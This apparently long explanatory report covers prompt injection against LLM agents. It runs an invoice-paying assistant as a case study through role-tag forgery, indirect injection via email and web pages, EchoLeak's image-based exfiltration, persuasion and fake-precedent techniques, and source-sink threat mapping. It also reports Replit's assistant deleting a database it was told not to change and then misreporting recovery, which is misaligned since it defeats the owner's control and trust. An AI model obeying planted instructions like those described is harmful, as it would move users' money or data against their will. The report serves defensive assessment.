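# Prompt injection: how attackers get AI applications to accept actions their users did not choose

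## What prompt injection is and why language models are open to it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a large language model, an AI system that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker puts instructions in material that the model is only supposed to process, such as an email, web page or document, and the model follows them as though they came from the developer or the user. If the software can only answer questions, the damage is a wrong or embarrassing answer. But many current products are agents, in which the model can use tools to send mail, run code or make payments. Prompt injection can make an agent take an action that nobody with authority over the system chose.

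A small firm might use an AI assistant that reads incoming email, keeps notes on suppliers and can pay their invoices. An attacker wants the assistant to accept changed bank details for one supplier, so that the next payment goes to the attacker's account. The attacker has no password or access to the firm's computers and can only send an email, but that may be enough because the assistant reads incoming email.

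### How an application assembles the context

A model works from its context, which is all the text the application gives it for one response. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 78 papers on attacks and defences, describes how an agent builds up this text in a loop. The application begins with the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and adds the user's request. Some applications also add documents fetched from a database. The model may reason in writing about what to do next, then generates a tool call, which names a tool and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software executes the call. The application adds the result to the context, and the model generates its next step from the enlarged text.

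In the firm's case, the system prompt describes the assistant's duties and its tools. The owner types a request to deal with today's invoices. The model calls the mail tool, which returns six emails, one of them from the attacker. The full text of all six goes into the context below the developer's instructions and the owner's request. The model's next tool call, which may be a payment, depends on all of that text.

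Wang and colleagues classify the system prompt and the user's request as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and retrieved documents and training data as partly trusted. A conventional program could isolate these inputs from one another, but an agent holds them all in a single context, with written separators between them.

The model receives this context as one sequence of tokens, which are numbered fragments of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The separators are also tokens and serve as role tags, with different ones opening the developer's turn, the user's turn, and a tool's output. Developers train their models to rank the system prompt above the user and to treat tool output as information that carries no authority. This ranking is a learned tendency, and once the attacker's email is in the sequence, no separate mechanism prevents its tokens from influencing the next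 action.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how weak the learned border between roles can be inside the models themselves. They trained probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity which role it is assigning to each token. To make sure the probes picked up only the tags, they trained them on identical stretches of neutral web text wrapped in five different role tags. Then they wrapped user messages from 200 real conversations in the tag for tool output. The style of the writing outweighed the tag, and across four models the probes gave this text a 76 to 88 per cent probability of being the user's and never more than 20 per cent of being a tool's.

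The same measurement predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues hid one fixed command, to send out a secret file, in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied only the words around it. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time when the command scored least like user text on the probes and 70 per cent when it scored most like user text. This is a correlation, and the surrounding words might also work in some way that the probes do not measure. The link held, though, when the researchers compared only attempts that claimed the same origin for the command. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters (a model's internal numbers), so the largest commercial systems remain untested by this method.

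Outsiders can forge role tags. In many models a role tag is a single reserved token, but an outsider can type the same characters into a document, as Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*. The tokenizer, the program on the server that cuts text into tokens, may then convert those characters into the reserved token. Zhan and colleagues compared this with a setting in which the tokenizer broke the forged tag into ordinary fragments, which changed the token numbers but not the text. On three of four model families, the change cut the share of test cases in which the agent called the attacker's tool by 39 to 66 percentage points. On the fourth, the difference was only 8 points, because the model recognised the imitation from its wording. A builder who controls the server can therefore remove part of the advantage of a forged tag, but an attacker can still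 write an email that sounds like the owner without using a tag.

Labels and warnings around outside text are worth having, but they give a buyer little evidence that an application is secure. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes them as useful engineering practice that does not create a hard security boundary.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

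The first public attacks were direct, meaning that the attacker typed the instructions into the system. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, was asked to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore that task and output something else, and the model followed it. A day later the software developer Simon Willison named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He explained that companies were building products by joining a fixed instruction to whatever text a customer supplied, so any customer could do what Goodside had done. Within days people got a recruitment company's Twitter bot, which replied automatically to posts about remote work, to reveal its developer's instructions and write threats.

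In an indirect injection, the attacker plants text where the system will later read it, without interacting with the system directly. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on computer security, published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which describes a recruiter's system instructed to score each CV against the requirements of a job. One candidate adds hidden text telling the system to approve the CV for interview, and the system acts on it. The recruiter, who is the legitimate user, sees a high score and has no reason to look for the cause. Like the firm's attacker, the candidate is a stranger whose document the system has to read.

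*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect injection and showed it on real products. The main target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and could read whatever page the user had open in the browser. The researchers put instructions in parts of a web page that a browser does not display, and Bing Chat followed them. They kept the page on their own machine so that nobody else would come across it. In one session, Bing Chat got a test user who was posing as a journalist to give a name, then urged him to open a link. The researchers had told it to persuade him, but not how. They also built mock applications with access to email, in which an email containing injected instructions made the assistant forward that same email to the user's contacts.

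Greshake and colleagues made two observations that matter for anyone who tests a product only through its chat window. Bing Chat's filters blocked some instructions when a user typed them but let them through when they arrived in a web page. In most cases, the model also kept following the injected instructions for the rest of the session. The researchers demonstrated these attacks but did not measure how often they succeed. They also found that planted text that swayed a programming assistant in small examples lost much of its effect inside larger programs. Still, the problem has persisted beyond the products they tested. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that four research teams had broken AI agents in four ways within ten days, all through the same flaw.

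Jailbreaking is a different attack from prompt injection, though many people use the terms interchangeably. A jailbreak tries to get a model to break the safety rules its maker trained into it, for instance to obtain instructions for making a drug. Willison (2024) objected to the confusion, and under his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires a combination of trusted and untrusted text. But a 2024 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, placed jailbreaking under direct injection, which Willison called a misclassification. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two widely used catalogues of threats, from OWASP and MITRE, also treat jailbreaking as a form of injection. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection only when the user's message imitates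 a source with more authority, such as the system prompt.

This matters when buying security products. Pillar Security, itself a vendor, complains that product pages advertise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which of these attacks the products address. A model can refuse every request for dangerous chemistry and still pay a forged invoice, because paying invoices breaks no safety rule and is what the firm installed the assistant to do.

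### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases that security engineers have known about for nearly thirty years. Programs use the SQL language to send commands to a database. A carelessly written program inserts text typed by a visitor, such as a username, directly into a prewritten command. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the username early and add a command of their own, such as one to delete a table, and the database executes it.

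Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with an empty slot for the username and supplies the username separately. The database determines the command's structure before it fills the slot, so nothing the visitor types can become part of the command, and programmers do not need to recognise malicious usernames.

In 2022 Willison hoped for the same thing in language models, an interface with one field for the instruction and others for data. He soon added that one OpenAI model accepted separate fields for instruction and input, and that injections in the input field still worked. By April 2023 he thought the idea would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on the existing architecture.

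According to David C, a database executes instructions and stores or compares data, whereas a language model processes both by predicting the next token. Separate fields for instructions and data at the interface do not help if the text from both ends up in one sequence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference to grammar. SQL has fixed rules by which a parser can tell a command from a value, but English does not. "Please use the new account from today" may be a request to the reader, a quotation, or part of an old thread about something else, and only interpretation can settle which. A preprint, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), claims to prove that models of the current type, which lack an enforced separation of control and data, cannot prevent injection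 perfectly. The claim does not cover other designs or limits that builders place outside the model.

David C therefore wants engineers to drop the SQL comparison and think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary one, for example by making it check whose request it is carrying out. A language model would have to make that check by interpreting the same text that confuses it, and David C doubts that anyone will ever remove the risk entirely.

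The new name changes what a builder worries about. A builder thinking of SQL injection looks for a way to keep commands out of the data, while one who expects that the deputy will eventually be confused asks what it could do in that state. David C says the worst case is equivalent to giving the attacker direct access to the tools. For the firm, that means giving a stranger access to the payment screen. A researcher at the security vendor Ox Security makes the same point in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*: "The agent already has the permissions it needs." OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* instead compares the attack to phishing and other social engineering. That fits the experience of the attack well, but an employee who doubts a change of bank details can phone the supplier, and the assistant can do so only if someone has built that step in.

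The SQL comparison also wrongly suggests that data is harmless as long as it is not treated as instructions. *ARGUS* (2026), a paper on defending agents, observes that users often leave key decisions open, such as which bill to pay, and that the agent has to settle them from what it reads. An owner who asks the assistant to pay this week's invoices lets the emails determine the amounts and account numbers. A false account number on a convincing invoice contains no instruction, so even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop it. This could be called invoice fraud, with "injection" kept for hidden commands, but the firm loses the money either way. Wang and colleagues found that existing tests mostly use tasks that the user's request specifies completely. Defences that ignore outside content therefore look better in these tests than they would at a firm whose assistant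 has to read invoices to pay them.

### Three meanings of "training" a system to accept an action

When people ask whether an attacker can train an assistant to accept an action, they may mean any of three things. These differ in what the attacker has altered, which affects where an auditor should look and how the firm can undo the harm. All three are forms of conditioning, which means making a system more ready to accept a later action. Only one involves training in the technical sense, which changes the model's weights, the numbers inside it that stay the same during ordinary use.

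| What sways the system | What persists | For how long | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the context | The text itself, within the session | Until the session ends or the text drops out of the context | The user of that session |
| A stored memory | A false fact or instruction in the assistant's notes | Until someone corrects or deletes the note | Everyone whose assistant reads those notes |
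| Changed weights | A disposition of the model | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | Everyone who uses that version of the model |

Most prompt injection belongs in the first row. When an assistant rejects new bank details and then accepts them after four more emails, its weights haven't changed, though it can look as if it has learned something. It is responding to a longer text. Starting a new session removes the influence but doesn't reverse a payment. The attacker's email also stays in the inbox, and if the assistant reads it again, the attack restarts even without any memory of the earlier session.

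Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the second kind in 2023 with a mock assistant that could save notes. An injection led the assistant to store part of the attacker's text. The researchers then reset the assistant, and it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the previous conversation from memory. That brought the planted text back into the context, and the assistant began following the attacker's instructions again. At the firm, a note that a supplier has changed banks could remain in memory after the session ends and the email is deleted. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia, quoted in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, warns that an assistant may act on such a note weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker. He adds that so far mainly security researchers have demonstrated the technique.

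To change a model's weights, an attacker has to get examples or ratings into its training data. This is called data poisoning, and Wang and colleagues treat it as a supply-chain attack. Their review includes work in which planted training examples gave a model a lasting response to a hidden trigger. An email to the firm doesn't change the weights by itself, but it could become a poisoned example later if the firm trained a model on its own correspondence or a provider trained one on customers' conversations. Defenders also retrain models on captured attacks to help them resist new ones, with uneven results. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports on tests in which the larger collection of attacks mostly produced the weaker defence.

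An auditor who finds the assistant accepting the wrong account can narrow down the cause by starting a new session with memory switched off and no access to the suspect email. If the behaviour disappears, the model's weights are probably not the cause. If it returns when memory is switched back on, the auditor should check the notes saved there. If the behaviour never went away, the auditor should read the system prompt and the retrieved documents before suspecting the model, since a mistaken or altered instruction there would produce the same behaviour and is much easier to check.

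## Finding where an attacker's text can enter and what it could trigger

If builders have to assume that an assistant will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions, they first need to find out whose text can reach it and what that text could make it do. Security engineers do this for ordinary software with source-and-sink analysis. A source is a place where an outsider's text enters, and a sink is a capability that does harm if that text controls it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies the method to agents. An attacker needs both a source and a sink. An assistant that reads strangers' mail but can only show its owner a summary has a source but can do little harm, and a payment tool is safe from injection as long as no outside text can influence it.

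OpenAI published this account in March, after concluding that it could not rely only on screening incoming content. Its main example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025 as an attack on ChatGPT. The email reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. Partway down, the attacker assures any assistant processing the email that it has full authority to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50 per cent of the time with one request, in which the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source on the process for new employees. That request all but tells the assistant to look for such an email, so the success rate for an ordinary summary could be much lower. A filter would still struggle to catch the email, a task OpenAI compares to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

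OpenAI also limits what a deceived agent can do. It compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, and separate software caps the refunds whatever the worker believes. In ChatGPT, Safe Url is meant to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, then either ask the user to confirm or block the transmission. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail earlier because its safety training makes the agent refuse. OpenAI is describing its own product and gives no figures for either safeguard.

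### Drawing the map

An assessor can build the map in four steps.

1. List every source. Go through everything the application can put in the context and write down who could have written it. That group is often larger than the people who normally do.
2. List every sink. Start with the tools and note which values the model can fill in, because a tool that pays any account number is more dangerous than one that pays only accounts already on file. Then look for effects that need no tool, such as other software acting on the model's verdict.
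3. Draw the paths. A path exists if text from the source can influence the context when the model is able to use the sink. In an agent with a single context, every source leads to every sink unless ordinary software keeps them apart. A sentence in the system prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in emails does not remove a path.
4. Rank each path by who can write to the source and what the sink can do. Harm that the firm cannot undo goes to the top.

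Sinks without tools are easy to miss. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, a report on criminal forums, cites a case from Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* in which a scam page contained hidden text meant to make an AI system that reviews advertisements approve it. For the attack to work, the system only had to give the wrong verdict. The equivalent at the invoice firm would be an assistant that marks invoices as checked for a colleague, who then pays any invoice with that mark.

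### The invoice assistant, path by path

The firm in the running example lists the address of its only mailbox on its website. The assistant can search the whole mailbox, including correspondence with customers and staff. It opens attachments because most invoices arrive as PDFs, and it opens web pages because the owner likes it to look up new suppliers. It keeps notes on suppliers, and it can send email from the firm's address and make bank transfers to any account number without anyone approving each transfer. Other companies wrote the tools that connect it to the mailbox and the bank. For each tool, the application adds a short description to the model's context, covering what the tool does and when to use it.

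The ratings below are judgements, for an assistant with no limits beyond the model's own training.

| Source | Who can write to it | Reading | Sending | Paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming mail | Anyone who has the address | Medium | High | Highest |
| Attachments | Anyone who has the address | Medium | High | Highest |
| Web pages | Anyone who can publish on a page that the assistant opens | Low | Medium | High |
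| Tool descriptions | The tool's maker, or someone who takes over its updates | Low | Medium | High |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose text the assistant may save as a note | Medium | High | Highest |

Mail and attachments rank first because any stranger can send them and their text could trigger a bank transfer, which is hard to reverse. Attachments have their own row because a PDF may contain text that the assistant reads but the owner doesn't see when opening the file.

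Reading mail rates lower than sending it because information the assistant has only read is still inside the firm. Reading matters because it brings private mail into the context, and a second tool can then send that mail out. The web tool can do this because opening a web address transmits the address to whoever runs the server, and an attacker can have the assistant write private information into that address. Web browsing therefore belongs in both lists, as a source of the attacker's text and as a way of sending information out.

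Web pages get a lower rating than email because an attacker who plants text on a page has to wait for the assistant to visit it. But if the assistant follows links in emails, the sender chooses the page, so the whole web page row should get the same rating as email.

Few people can change a tool's description, but the changed text would be in the context of every session that offers the tool. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, lists both tools and data as ways for an attack to enter, and warns that an attack may need no input from the user. The firm would be exposed to such an attack if it set the assistant to process mail automatically every morning.

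Outsiders cannot write to the stored notes directly, so their row has the same rating as the most exposed source the assistant saves notes from, which here is incoming mail. Planted notes can also spread to other agents. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) reports a simulation with six coding agents in which planted text spread from one to the next through files they kept between sessions.

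The table also helps the firm decide where to start. Screening incoming mail would lower the risk in one row at best, while limiting the payment tool to accounts that the owner had entered would lower it throughout the last column.

A first list of sources is unlikely to be complete. Constantin describes how Manifold Security found in July that any other extension installed in the browser could forge a user's click and get Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, to read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. This happened silently if the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking. The attack exploited a missing check on clicks and needed no planted text, so it falls outside prompt injection as most people define it. It still belongs on the map because it triggers the same sinks.

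### EchoLeak and the sink that was not on the list

EchoLeak is a good case to test the method on because its discoverers documented it from end to end. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported the flaw privately to Microsoft. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software flaws. The Spanish government's record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates its severity as critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

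Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from Aim Labs' account. It began with a single outside email that contained no malware and was worded as an ordinary business request to the human recipient. That wording got it past the classifier Microsoft used to catch injections. The email then sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot's search brought it into the context. People call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee had to do nothing beyond asking Copilot a question.

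Copilot could read whatever the employee could. UNU's *The silent threat lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* lists emails, stored files, shared documents and Teams conversations. Getting the information out was harder because Copilot could not send email on its own. An assessor who had listed only its tools would have found no way to do it, but the researchers found one in how answers were displayed. They got Copilot to write an answer that, as soon as it was displayed, made the employee's own software send a request containing the stolen information to an outside server. Microsoft removed outside links from answers and restricted which servers the display could contact. The attack got round both protections, the second by going through a Microsoft service on the approved list.

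The email also contained a line telling Copilot not to mention it. The employee would have seen at most a broken image, with nothing to connect it to a stranger's message. An assessor of the invoice assistant therefore has to check how the application displays an answer as well as what the tools do. If the display loads images from outside addresses, removing the email tool only partly removes the assistant's ability to send data out. The application should also log which emails and documents went into each context, since the answer may not show which ones influenced it.

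Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and disclosed it on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot has since begun to strip certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages in some situations. Keeping outside messages out of the context closes this route for an attacker's text, but the answers then ignore what customers and suppliers have written, which would make an invoice assistant unworkable.

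The paper's title calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The product was real, but Microsoft said that nobody had used the flaw in an actual attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. In the vulnerability record published by GCVE (2025), CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists exploitation as "none" but judges that an attacker could automate the attack. The word "first" is also disputable, because Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, all of which combined private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out.

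### What people have planted on the web

Researchers created EchoLeak, but the easiest place to find injections planted by other people is the public web. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) describes a search of Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots hold 2 to 3 billion pages each. Google first searched for phrases common in injections, then had its Gemini model judge whether each suspicious text belonged on its page, and finally had people check the results. Most of the initial hits were harmless, because articles that explain prompt injection contain the same phrases.

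Some of the genuine injections were pranks by site owners, such as hidden instructions to change the tone of the summary. Others asked AI systems to add useful context for readers or to promote the site owner's business over competitors. Some tried to keep AI agents off the site or waste their time. Among the malicious injections, Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and some pages with commands to delete files from the machine of anyone using an AI assistant. It thought the deletion commands were unlikely to succeed, and it saw little use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

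The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so that could be a rise from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The snapshots also differ in size, so some of the growth could come from a larger snapshot unless Google corrected for this. On the firm's map, the scan is relevant only to the row for web pages. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and doesn't show what arrives in a private mailbox. A search for stock phrases would also miss a message as smoothly written as the one in OpenAI's example.

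*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani, a researcher at the security vendor Forcepoint, describes cases from live sites, two of which try to trigger payments. One page hid an instruction to send $5,000 through a PayPal link, with the steps for confirming the payment. Another used metadata, which browsers do not display, to direct AI systems to a payment link for a donation. Both attacks would need an agent that can browse and pay in the same session, as the invoice assistant can.

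Sewani takes the detail in the PayPal instruction as a sign that whoever wrote it meant it for immediate use. That may be right, but several of the ten cases look more like jokes. One is an instruction to write a poem about corn, and another is an instruction to insert the word "cows" repeatedly. The case Sewani ranks as the most technically sophisticated is labeled "AI funnies", which Sewani interprets as camouflage. Sewani concludes that every case ends in a real-world action, but describes no agent that took one. The article ends with a notice that Forcepoint's customers are protected against the threat.

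Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares findings that Google and Forcepoint published in the same week. Neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint suspects organised tooling because similar templates turned up on several sites.

### Criminal tools and reported incidents

Evidence about email comes mostly from companies that sell security products. In a Forcepoint laboratory test, described in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney hid an instruction in an email given to an AI summariser. The summariser had no defences, so the test confirms that the attack can work through email but doesn't show how often it would work on a commercial product.

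Criminals are at least preparing to try this. Proofpoint reported in July 2026 that people on closed forums were advertising tools, from about $150 a month, that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Calendar invitations are a source missing from the firm's table. In Proofpoint's example, the invitation appeared in the victim's calendar before anyone had accepted it, and an assistant that summarised the day's meetings would have read it. The example PDF contained an instruction to send out spreadsheets, and none of the scanners on VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, flagged it. Its only harmful content was text, so a clean antivirus result does not make an attachment a trusted source.

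But an advertisement for a criminal tool doesn't prove that the tool works. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would process the text in that PDF as its makers intend, because of where the text sits in the file. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) points out that an agent can encounter planted text without following it, and that Proofpoint had not established that exploitation was widespread. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) quotes a Proofpoint researcher as saying that most reporting so far has come from research and speculation. In May, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) put the number of documented victims at a handful.

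These admissions are fairly credible because the companies would profit from a more alarming account. According to Proofpoint, criminals have little reason to change their methods because deceiving people still works well enough. Some victims may also never have noticed, since an attack like EchoLeak hides its own cause. Nobody has published figures that a firm could use to estimate its chance of being attacked, so it has good reason to rank paths by access and possible harm, which it can check for itself.

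Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* summarises the 2026 edition of an annual review of agent security by OWASP, a security non-profit. A year earlier, OWASP had listed plausible threats. It can now cite registered flaws, vendors' warnings or breach reports for nearly every category of risk, and it links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its list for agents. That count doesn't show that prompt injection drives most failures, as the headline claims, because one category may contain a single incident and another a hundred.

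Most of the new attack data comes from coding agents, which write and run programs. They make up 28 of the 53 projects that OWASP tracks. The most security warnings, 57, are for n8n, a platform for automating office workflows, followed by Anthropic's Claude Code with 22. These totals depend partly on how many researchers examine a product and how openly its maker reports faults, so they are not a reliable ranking of danger.

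Whoever can publish an update to a tool can usually rewrite its description too, so several of the incidents bear on the row for tool descriptions. Someone published fifteen clean versions of postmark-mcp, a package that connects agents to an outside service, and then added one line of code that sent data out. Checking the fifteenth version would not have revealed what the next one contained. In March 2026, users downloaded a tampered version of LiteLLM, a component of many agent systems, nearly 47,000 times in the three hours it was online. In both attacks, the malicious code ran like any other program and did not depend on manipulating a model.

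A command that seems harmless can also be a sink, as a flaw in the coding tool Cursor showed. Cursor let users pre-approve such commands, but an attacker could tamper with the environment in which they ran so that an approved command did something harmful. The invoice firm could make the same mistake. Restricting payments to accounts on file lowers the last column of the table only if the assistant can't edit the file. If it can update a supplier's record from an email, an attacker can target the record instead, and the payment that follows will look normal.

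A list of sinks is useful even when there is no attacker. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database after its user had told it to change nothing, then wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. OWASP argues that an injected instruction would have used the same permission.

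## How an attacker gets an action accepted within one session

Even if the assistant can read the inbox and use the payment tool, it may ignore the attacker's email or point it out to the owner. The attacker needs text that makes the payment look like the obvious next step, which is often possible because language models adapt to whatever is in their context.

### Learning from the context

Suppose the firm's owner types three supplier names, each followed by a code made from the supplier's initials and town, and then a fourth name. A language model will usually produce the fourth code by the same rule, although nobody trained it on that rule. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model picks up the pattern from the examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights.

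In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) say the mechanism is still largely unknown but offer a partial explanation. They show that, for a standard building block of these models, processing a text with its context is mathematically equivalent to processing it without the context but with slightly altered weights. The alteration depends on the context, so a session can have an effect much like a small amount of training, but the alteration disappears when the context does.

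Models also pick up roles and precedents from their context. If the context reads like the correspondence of an accounts clerk who updates bank details on request, the model will probably continue with another update, even if the context contains no instruction to make one.

The change can also come suddenly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats in-context learning as a shift in how strongly a model favours one reading of its context over another. As examples accumulated, the shift followed an S-shaped curve, slow at first and then steep. The researchers could predict where the steep part would come, and they connect it to many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills the context with examples of a model breaking its rules. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) gives a formula for such a curve:

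p(N) = p₀ + (q − p₀) · σ(b + γN^(1−α))

N is the length of the context, p₀ and q are the model's accuracy before and after the change, and σ is the logistic function, which produces the S shape. The negative number b represents initial scepticism, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further evidence loses value. The tipping point comes where the bracket equals zero, at N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)). With invented values of b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the tipping point is 16 units of context, and doubling γ lowers it to 4.

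The formula was fitted to models learning the structure of a graph, so it can't predict how many emails an attacker would need. Researchers still disagree about whether models weigh evidence this way or mostly copy recent patterns. But the shape of the curve is a warning to testers that an assistant may refuse four similar messages and still accept the fifth.

More text doesn't always help the attacker, though. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes tests on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old OpenAI model, that varied which tool result contained the injection. The injection succeeded in 12 of 20 trials when placed in the first result, 4 of 20 in the second, 2 of 20 in the third, and none in the fourth or fifth. With so few trials, the true success rate for the fourth and fifth results could be as high as 16 per cent. The paper treats only the first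 three results as part of the agent's normal sequence, so in some trials at the last two positions the agent may have finished before it reached the injection.

### Claimed authority and claimed agreement

*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) classifies injections by how the attacker builds the text around a fixed request. An attacker who wants a payment can keep the request the same and change its apparent source, the reason given for it or the situation in which it seems to arise. A forged role tag changes the apparent source, while an email that claims in ordinary prose to speak for the finance director supplies a reason to comply. The model is trained to rank emails and other tool results below the developer and the user, and a claim of authority works when the model fails to apply that training.

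When an attacker claims authority for an action, the model infers that someone entitled to approve it has already done so. In the log, a tester would see the assistant refer to an approval and then act on it without looking it up. The attacker's message would be the only source of that approval in the whole context.

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, measured how well such appeals work. They planted texts in copies of six popular websites, including Gmail and LinkedIn, and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked a planted button or link. Attacks on six models from 2025 succeeded in 25 per cent of 3,780 runs, ranging from 13 per cent for GPT-5 to 43 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers used seven principles of human persuasion equally often, so a success rate for each can be calculated from their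 counts. Appeals to what others do succeeded in 32 per cent of runs, appeals to consistency with earlier commitments in 31 per cent, and appeals to authority in 24 per cent. These rates don't isolate the effect of persuasion, because every text also contained a technique aimed at language models. Whether the agent was shown a button or a link mattered more than any of the principles. In a controlled comparison on the Gmail copy, 46 per cent of attacks with a button succeeded against Claude Sonnet 3.7, compared with 6 per cent of those with a link.

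An attacker can also claim that an action was already decided on, so that the model infers it is only carrying out that decision. *LivePI* (2026), a set of tests for agents, includes an email that imitates a chain of earlier messages and presents the attacker's goal as an approved workflow. The quoted messages that appear in the log would either be missing from the mailbox or differ from the originals there.

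Checking for missing messages won't catch an attacker who cites real ones. *ContextLure* (2026) considers an attacker who can read part of a real conversation between a user and an agent, for instance through a malicious plugin, and can later plant one message. The attacker can build the request around details that the agent will find to be true. Similarly, a correct invoice number in an email doesn't prove that the supplier sent it, because other people may have seen the invoice.

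Even a small reference to the user's task can help an injection succeed. Korgul and colleagues changed at most a fifth of the wording in their planted texts to mention what the user had asked for. On a calendar task, successful attacks rose from 7 to 39 out of 210. They warn against generalising from this because the sample was small. They had also picked the two tasks on which agents were most vulnerable, and successful attacks on GPT-5 rose only from one to two in 35 attempts. An attacker targeting the invoice firm would hardly need to guess the task, because anyone who writes to a firm's accounts address can assume that the reader is processing invoices.

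### Precedents and small steps

An attacker uses in-context learning most directly by supplying a run of examples, such as a history in which suppliers ask for changes and someone makes them without objection. The model infers that such changes are routine. The history may even include fake assistant replies, which Damianakis and Psounis class with forged role tags because they imitate the format of a real conversation. In tests by Korgul and colleagues, planted texts that demonstrated such a pattern succeeded in 30 per cent of runs, compared with 15 per cent for planted commands to ignore the agent's instructions.

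This is one of the easier mechanisms for a tester to detect. The application should keep its own record of every tool call, separate from the text the model reads. If the context describes five earlier changes of bank details and the record contains none, somebody invented them.

An attacker can build a real history of cooperation through small requests. The first is harmless, the next slightly less so, and each action the assistant takes becomes a precedent for the next. A supplier's contact might first ask the assistant to confirm receipt of an invoice, then to correct a phone number, and mention a bank only much later. By then the model's context shows that it has been helping this person all along. Each log entry can look reasonable next to the one before it, so the tester has to compare the last action with what the owner originally asked for.

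Staged deception may earn an attacker more without an injection than with one. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) describes agents facing staged deception with and without injected instructions. For most models, the injection reduced the money lost. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, lost ¥3,536 on average without it and ¥891 with it. According to the paper, the injection cut the deception short because the agent either paid a small sum early or refused altogether.

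The same tests suggest that resisting deception and resisting injected instructions are separate abilities. When the researchers added injections, one of their vulnerability scores rose from 18.1 to 68.8 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 16.9 to 42.5 per cent for GPT-6, but fell from 35.0 to 15.6 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The researchers think Opus detected the injection and became more cautious about everything else. If so, an assistant that does well on tests that use crude injections could still do badly against a plausible supplier whose messages contain no recognisable injection.

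### The email that OpenAI published

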